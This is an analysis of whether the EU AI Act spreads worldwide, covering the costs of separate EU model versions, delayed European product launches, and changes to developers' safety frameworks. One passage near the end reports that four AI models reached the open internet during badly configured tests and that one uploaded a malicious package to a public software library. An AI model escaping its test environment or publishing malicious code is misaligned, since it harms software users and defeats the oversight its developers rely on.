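By contrast, even the $1 billion developer would confine a filter to Europe if using it worldwide cost more than 0.2% of its non-EU profit. The cost alone would rarely stop small companies from doing this, but they may lack the engineers to do it well.

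#### Compliance costs that grow with use

A filter can be too expensive to run worldwide even if no customer objects to it. Suppose our developer spends $10 billion a year serving customers outside the EU, and the filter adds 1% to that cost. Using it everywhere would cost an extra $100 million a year, fifty times the $2 million cost of confining it to Europe. If the filter adds only 0.01%, or $1 million, the developer will use it everywhere as long as doing so loses less than another $1 million a year from customers who dislike it.

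The same $100 million would matter much less if a second version required separate pre-training. It would offset a fifth of the $500 million the developer would save by having one model, so the break-even would fall from 5% to 4%.

### What happens to a report, a filter and a dataset

#### A safety report

If the report a developer owes the AI Office costs $3 million, the developer has to pay that whichever model it sells in America. The report doesn't make the American model worse, so the developer has no reason to build a second version and sells one product.

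Delay could be more expensive than the report. If the developer held back a new model everywhere for two weeks to finish the report, and that model would have raised its $10 billion of annual non-EU profit by 10%, it would lose about $38 million. But it could release the model in America on time and in Europe two weeks later. If the report is late, the cheapest option is therefore to launch the same model later in Europe.

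#### An EU-only output filter

Suppose a developer has a filter that stops its chatbot from reproducing song lyrics. Confining the filter to the EU would cost $2 million. Using it elsewhere as well would cost $5 million: $1 million in computing and $4 million in lost profit, because some customers dislike it. The developer therefore turns the filter off outside the EU, which is $3 million cheaper.

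However, American songwriters can sue too. If the filter saved the developer $4 million a year in expected American legal costs, leaving it on everywhere would cost only $1 million, and songwriters in Nashville would get the same protection as those in Munich. With amounts this small, one lawsuit or one large customer can reverse the decision, so a forecast for a particular filter needs to consider much more than EU law.

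#### A restricted training dataset

Now suppose that the EU barred models trained on works whose owners had opted out. Experiments with small models suggest that quality would fall most in specialised fields such as biomedical research. Suppose also that customers in these fields provide $1 billion of the developer's $10 billion in non-EU profit, and that the developer would lose a fifth of this business with the restricted model. It would then lose $200 million, or 2% of its non-EU profit. That is less than the cost of separate pre-training, so the developer would sell the restricted model everywhere. It would train a second model only if it expected to lose more than half of its business in these fields.

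A cheaper way to make the second version would change the result. If the developer could train on permitted works first, then spend $50 million on further training to add the others for its non-EU version, the break-even would fall to 0.5%. With a 2% loss, making two versions would then leave the developer $150 million better off. It is uncertain whether this method would satisfy a strict EU rule, but the potential gain is large enough that the developer would probably seek legal advice.

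The developer might also find a cheaper way to keep one model. If licensing the most valuable works for $40 million would recover nearly all the lost quality, it would do that instead. The cost of retraining from scratch is therefore an upper limit on what a training rule can make a developer spend, and the choice between one model and two depends on the cheapest method that works.

### Common errors

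The comparison should exclude money that the developer has to spend for Europe anyway. Suppose a company has spent $30 million on lawyers, tests and documents for the EU. Extending its filter to the rest of the world would cost $1 million, while confining it to Europe would cost $2 million, so the company should extend it. Someone who adds the $30 million to the cost of worldwide compliance will wrongly predict a separate EU version.

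The opposite mistake is to count a developer's whole research budget as part of the cost of a second model. On Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, this would overstate the cost of a second set of final training runs by a factor of about ten.

Cost estimates should also separate duties that require retraining from those that don't. A developer can add a filter without retraining, so applying the $500 million cost of retraining to it would imply that the developer would accept a 5% loss of profit to avoid having two versions, when the real figure may be 0.02%. But a developer can't simply switch off a safeguard that comes from the training data.

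Revenue is a poor substitute for profit when comparing the options. Suppose a developer that sells only the compliant model loses 1% of its $20 billion in non-EU sales, or $200 million. If serving the lost customers would have cost half that amount, profit falls by only $100 million. A second version costing $150 million would then seem worthwhile based on revenue, but building it would leave the developer $50 million worse off. If the developer instead keeps its customers by cutting prices, profit falls by the full $200 million because it still has to serve them.

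Operating profit can mislead too. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Both figures include spending on research for future models, which the company pays for whether it sells one version or two. Using the first-half loss would imply that Anthropic had no profit outside Europe to protect, even though its customers were paying billions of dollars more than it cost to serve them.

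## What developers have done so far

If cost were the only consideration, a developer would sell one model worldwide when a separate EU version would need its own training run, and would treat Europeans differently when a setting based on the user's location was enough. Developers' conduct up to December 2026 fits this prediction. They have launched products late in the EU and left out features there, but none is known to have trained a second large model for Europeans. This is weak evidence, because the Commission hasn't yet ordered a change that would require retraining, and most of the delays had little to do with the AI Act.

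### How often Europeans wait for a model

Markeviciute (2026) reported in July, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that Europeans were getting some advanced language models later than Americans, or not at all. The study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared releases in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release.

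The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study's total of 68 cases therefore seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the most important regulatory cause, especially its effect on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked anything.

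Only one of the models that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities reached Europeans later than Americans. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in Europe 71 days after its US release. But it released the API in both places at the same time, so European programmers could use the model from the first day.

Delays have generally become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied. GovAI suggests that the companies had become better at compliance and more eager to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

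The study can't show what effect the Act will eventually have, because it covers only ten months in which the duties applied, all before the Commission could enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' warning that enforcement might create barriers later. The sample also leaves out Chinese and European developers, and the study would count a model as released on time even if the developer had put a stricter filter on it in the EU than in the US.

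The reasons are less certain than the dates, because public sources often give only a company's own explanation, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in blaming it. CEPA reported that many European policymakers believed American companies were slowing their launches on purpose to undermine the new rules. The companies insisted they were being prudent.

The UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, but applied it differently. Arnal's main example in *AI at Risk in the EU* is Meta. British authorities quickly decided that the company could train its model on its own users' data, while the EU's many authorities interpreted the same rules in different ways. Arnal therefore blames the implementation of the GDPR rather than its text. GovAI similarly attributes the gap between 11% and 7% to tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU.

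### What Europeans got late, and why

The table lists the best-known recent cases. In each, the visible difference was who could use the product. None is known to have involved different model weights.

| Product | Who had to wait | How long | Cause given or most likely | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 and 2025 | People and companies based in the EU | The licences set no end date | Data protection law | Permission to use the weights |
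| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | iPhone and iPad users in the EU | About five months | Digital Markets Act | Access on some devices |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | iPhone and iPad users in the EU | Apple gave no date | Digital Markets Act | Access on some devices |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, 2026 | The EU's cybersecurity agency | More than three months after an agreement in principle | Talks over terms and a US export order | Access |
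| OpenAI's Dots, 2026 | Consumers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland | 64 days | Unclear, but probably not the AI Act | Access |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Everyone in the EU | 90 days | Unclear | Access, and some local services |

#### Meta's licences

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Its larger models were multimodal, so they could handle images as well as text. The licence did not allow people living in the EU, or companies with their main place of business there, to use those models, but it did let them use the text-only ones. Every Llama 4 model released in April 2025 was multimodal, so the same exclusion covered them all. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta had released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe.

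The exclusion still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the models. A software firm in Porto wasn't allowed to build a chatbot with Llama 4, but a bakery there could use one built by a firm in Texas. Meta was limiting its own legal risk more than it was keeping the models away from Europeans.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Meta's delays that year to the GDPR, Apple's to the Digital Markets Act and OpenAI's to the AI Act. The link to the AI Act is somewhat doubtful, because in November 2024 the duties for general-purpose models were still nine months away. OpenAI can at most have been preparing for them or worrying about other parts of the Act.

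The exclusion did not change what Meta sold outside Europe. Meta also didn't need a second model, because it could make the exclusion with a paragraph in a licence.

#### Apple's assistants

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. That law, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires them, among other things, to let rivals' products work with their own. iPhones in the US got the first features in October 2024, and iPhones in the EU got them at the end of March 2025.

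Apple did much the same in June 2026 with Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that Siri AI would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU when the new operating systems came out. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for also supporting other companies' assistants, including a plan to introduce the feature over 18 months.

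Europeans could still get Siri AI on a Mac, an Apple Watch or a Vision Pro headset. This makes it believable that Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads because of the Digital Markets Act, as the company said, and not the AI Act. The Commission had applied the strictest part of the Digital Markets Act to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems, but not to the Mac's. If the underlying model had broken the AI Act, Apple would have had the same problem on all its devices.

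Apple's response also gives reason to doubt that strict EU rules will spread. The Commission wanted Apple to open its system to rival assistants. Apple chose to leave Siri AI out in Europe and released it in the United States without the openness the Commission had asked for.

#### Why the EU got Mythos late

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and gave only vetted organisations access, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides then spent months working out what kind of access ENISA would get. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the remaining problem was how to guarantee secure access on the European side.

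On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. A few days earlier, the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. European officials had to wait until September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic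 grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, and Britain's AI Security Institute didn't either, according to Techzine's source.

So the delay came from negotiations and from Washington, and the AI Act may have shortened it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Act's safety duties became enforceable on 2 August, and that the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and gave ENISA access within about a week. But the Commission hasn't said whether pressure influenced Anthropic, and 30 members of the European Parliament had already called for access in May.

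The American order is more informative about the Brussels Effect than the EU's wait. CMOtech reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from other users when they opened the model, so an order about foreign nationals cut off all customers, including Americans. S, the cost of sorting customers in the profit condition, was too high to meet by that evening. A rule about nationality is hard to apply selectively, whereas a rule about people in the EU needs little more than a location check. The EU's rules would spread further if developers found it harder to separate the customers covered by the rules from everyone else.

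#### OpenAI's Dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, assistants that run continuously on their own cloud computers and can offer help before a user asks. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported that individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland couldn't use them, while customers on the Business Premium plan could use them everywhere.

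An accountant in Berlin might therefore have had a Dot at the office but not at home. The AI Act doesn't easily explain this, since a provider's duties for a model don't depend on which subscription a customer has, and the Act doesn't apply in the UK or Switzerland. Data protection is a better guess, because both countries have privacy laws like the EU's and a Dot connects to a person's email and calendar. That guess is based only on who was left out.

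On 13 November, OpenAI's Dots appeared in European users' apps for a few hours by mistake, according to *ChatGPT do Evropy na moment pustilo úžasnou funkci* (Kurfürst, 2026). If a mistake could turn the product on, OpenAI had probably blocked European access with a setting rather than building a separate version. Six days later, OpenAI still excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland from a new mobile app built around Dots, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

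OpenAI opened Dots to European consumers on 2 December. Stegmüller (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported that both Plus and Pro subscribers in Germany now had access. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI Dots*, noted that only Americans could buy things through ChatGPT's wallet. That restriction applies to all non-Americans, so it has no obvious connection with EU law.

#### Meta's Muse

Meta's rival assistant, Muse, took longer to reach the EU. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, reports that it launched in the US on 8 September and in the UK two weeks before the EU. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that Muse was available to adults in the EU. Meta planned to later add local shopping and travel partners and a version for its AI glasses.

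The British launch gives a rough upper limit on how much of the delay EU law can explain. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, yet people there waited about eleven weeks, compared with about thirteen in the EU. If Meta would otherwise have launched in both places together, EU-only rules delayed the EU launch by about two weeks. An earlier OpenAI product, Operator, which could use a web browser, also reached the UK before the EU. It launched in the UK and several other countries in February 2025 and in the EU on 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

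Competition may have kept these delays short. Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all launched such assistants within about six weeks of each other. OpenAI reached European consumers first, and Meta followed five days later. Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since October, hadn't reached consumers there by 3 December.

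### Safety frameworks before and after August 2025

A de facto effect is harder to see than a late launch, because it looks like a company doing the same thing everywhere. The leading developers' safety frameworks are an obvious place to look for one. In its framework, a developer describes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The same framework normally covers a model in every country.

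The frameworks are older than the EU's requirements. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

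System cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, are older still. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Companies were publishing these documents before the EU's rules, so the rules can only have influenced later changes to them. The Code of Practice may resemble the documents partly because its drafters copied the companies.

#### Google

The best candidate is a change Google DeepMind made in September 2025, two months after the code was published. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The second version, from February 2025, had none. Manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the code must always assess, but California's SB 53 doesn't include it in its definition of catastrophic risk.

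The timing and content are consistent with EU influence. But Google said the new threshold built on its own research into manipulation, which had begun earlier. Google might have added the threshold without the code, perhaps a year later or in a different form.

Google also began publishing its documents sooner. It published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing a preview in March 2025, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day that November. There are several competing explanations for the change. British politicians had publicly accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over the first card, and California had just passed a law requiring a report with each new model.

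#### OpenAI

OpenAI, by contrast, moved away from the EU's approach to manipulation. Its first Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as one of the main risks to track, but the April 2025 revision dropped it from that list and left it mostly to usage rules and other policies. A March 2025 draft of the EU code had listed harmful manipulation as a risk that companies would have to assess.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In the system card, OpenAI assessed GPT-5 under the three categories that remained after the April revision: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It may well have assessed manipulation in its confidential documents for the AI Office. If so, it complied with the code without changing its public framework.

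OpenAI also presented the code in European terms. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it linked the code to a campaign for European AI infrastructure and urged the EU to consider how its rules affect the pace of adoption.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy changed more than either of the others, and some of the changes left it with fewer fixed promises. The May 2025 version committed Anthropic to having certain safeguards in place before going further with more dangerous models, although it could lower that standard if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the promise to pause alone. It also introduced public risk reports every few months.

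The regular reports resemble the updates that the EU code requires at least every six months for the most capable models. They also resemble the summaries of internal risks that California requires, normally every three months. The weaker promise on pausing can't be an effect of EU law, which didn't require that change.

Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, written for California's SB 53 rather than the EU AI Act. eTrade for all describes SB 53 as the first enforceable American system aimed at the most powerful models.

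#### xAI

xAI may be a better example of EU influence, because it started from so little. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but missed the deadline. The finished framework appeared in August 2025, about three weeks after xAI agreed to sign the code's safety chapter.

However, xAI had also made the Seoul promise, and critics had complained since May that the document was missing. The EU may have set a deadline for something xAI had already promised to do. That would still be an effect, though a smaller one than persuading a company to do something new.

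#### Separating Brussels from Sacramento

The months from August to December 2025 are the best period for this kind of comparison because the EU duties already applied and those in California's SB 53 didn't, although companies knew that SB 53 was coming. From January 2026, almost any change to a safety framework could be a response to either law.

The content of a change is better evidence of its cause than its date. California's rules are enough to explain why a developer starts publishing its framework. The EU is more likely to be the cause if a developer adds an assessment of manipulation, gives independent researchers free access to a version with few safeguards, or bases a reporting deadline on the EU's list of incidents. Of these changes, public documents clearly show only Google's manipulation threshold, and OpenAI's example shows that a signatory can comply without such a threshold.

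### Data summaries and accident reports

The public summary of training data is a clearer test of EU law's influence, because only the EU's template includes a list of the most heavily scraped websites. A developer that publishes this list for a model it also sells in America is very probably doing so because of EU law.

The companies' record is poor so far. Some developers still hadn't published a summary of their training data a year after the duty began, when the Commission sent its first formal questions. Publishing a summary tells outsiders more about a model but doesn't change the model itself, unless the developer avoids training on a website because it doesn't want to name it.

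The EU code asks companies to report accidents to the AI Office but doesn't oblige them to tell the public, so public accident reports are less closely tied to EU law than they appear. In September 2026, Anthropic went beyond the code by publishing an assessment, available worldwide, of how four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. According to The Next Web, one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic may have published the assessment because people outside the company had been affected and would have found out.

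The US government is also shaping these procedures. Bove reported that after the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. If European users benefit from that plan in 2027, it will be due more to an American export order than to the AI Act.

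### What 3,000 companies wrote about the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, analysed public disclosures about AI from almost 3,000 companies worldwide. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, presents the results as a sign that the Act is already having a global effect. Nearly half of the companies that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the US.

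That is good evidence that companies outside Europe know about the law, but much weaker evidence that EU rules apply to their products elsewhere. An American bank with a branch in Frankfurt, for example, might tell its investors about the Act because of its duties in the EU, without needing to change anything for its customers in Chicago.

The share is also easy to misread because it counts only companies that cited the Act. If 300 of the 3,000 companies cited it and 145 of those were based outside the EU, the share would be "nearly half", but non-EU companies that cited the Act would make up fewer than 5% of the whole sample. If 2,000 companies cited it, the same share would mean about a third of the sample. A change over time would be more informative than either number, especially if companies began to describe particular EU requirements that they followed in other countries.

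Most companies in a sample this large also use AI models made by someone else. A supermarket chain, for example, can mention the Act because it uses software to screen job applicants, which falls under the rules for high-risk systems. It doesn't control the weights of the model behind that software. Even OpenAI or Google could mention the Act in an annual report whether they had added a safeguard worldwide, run a filter only in Europe, or changed nothing. Lawyers often add such sentences to warn investors about possible fines.

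The article predicts that many global companies will find it too complicated to run separate systems of AI governance for different markets. That may be true of committees and paperwork, but the article also says that American companies responded to the EU's earlier rules on online platforms by redesigning only their European services. The same would probably happen again wherever companies can easily vary a product by location. The article argues that the Act should be judged by whether people can understand, challenge and get redress for harmful uses of AI, rather than by mentions in company policies.

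### How to recognise a de facto effect

Four conditions distinguish a de facto effect from a coincidence. A case that doesn't meet all four isn't evidence that EU law has spread through companies' choices, though it may still benefit users.

1. The EU demands something specific. "Manage risks responsibly" is too vague, because every developer says it does that already. A list of the most scraped domains or an assessment of manipulation is specific enough to look for. The demand also has to come from the law in question, which rules out counting Siri AI's absence from European iPhones for or against the AI Act.

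2. The developer changes something afterwards. This requires an older version for comparison, since a framework from 2026 may repeat promises from 2023. Companies also prepare for laws before they apply. The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared in November 2024, so a change made in early 2025 can still count if it follows the draft closely and the company had no earlier plan for it.

3. The same change reaches people outside the EU. For a document, it is enough to read it from another country. For a safeguard, somebody has to test the product. Researchers could send the same few hundred requests from accounts in Munich and São Paulo, repeat each one several times because a model's answers vary, and compare how often it refuses. They have already done something similar with cookie banners. Matching refusal rates would suggest that both cities get the same safeguards, although a test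 of this kind can miss rare requests and can't show why the developer made them the same.

4. No other explanation fits better. The usual rivals are state law, an earlier promise, a lawsuit, a large customer's contract or the developer's own research. One way to weigh them is to find a developer with little reason to care about the EU. If a company that sells nothing there makes the same change in the same month, the EU probably didn't cause it. Internal emails or a statement to a court would be better still, but they seldom become public.

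Google's manipulation threshold meets the first three conditions. Under the fourth, the main rival explanation is Google's own research. The list of scraped domains meets all four conditions wherever a developer has published it. No public evidence yet shows that a change to a model's weights meets all four.
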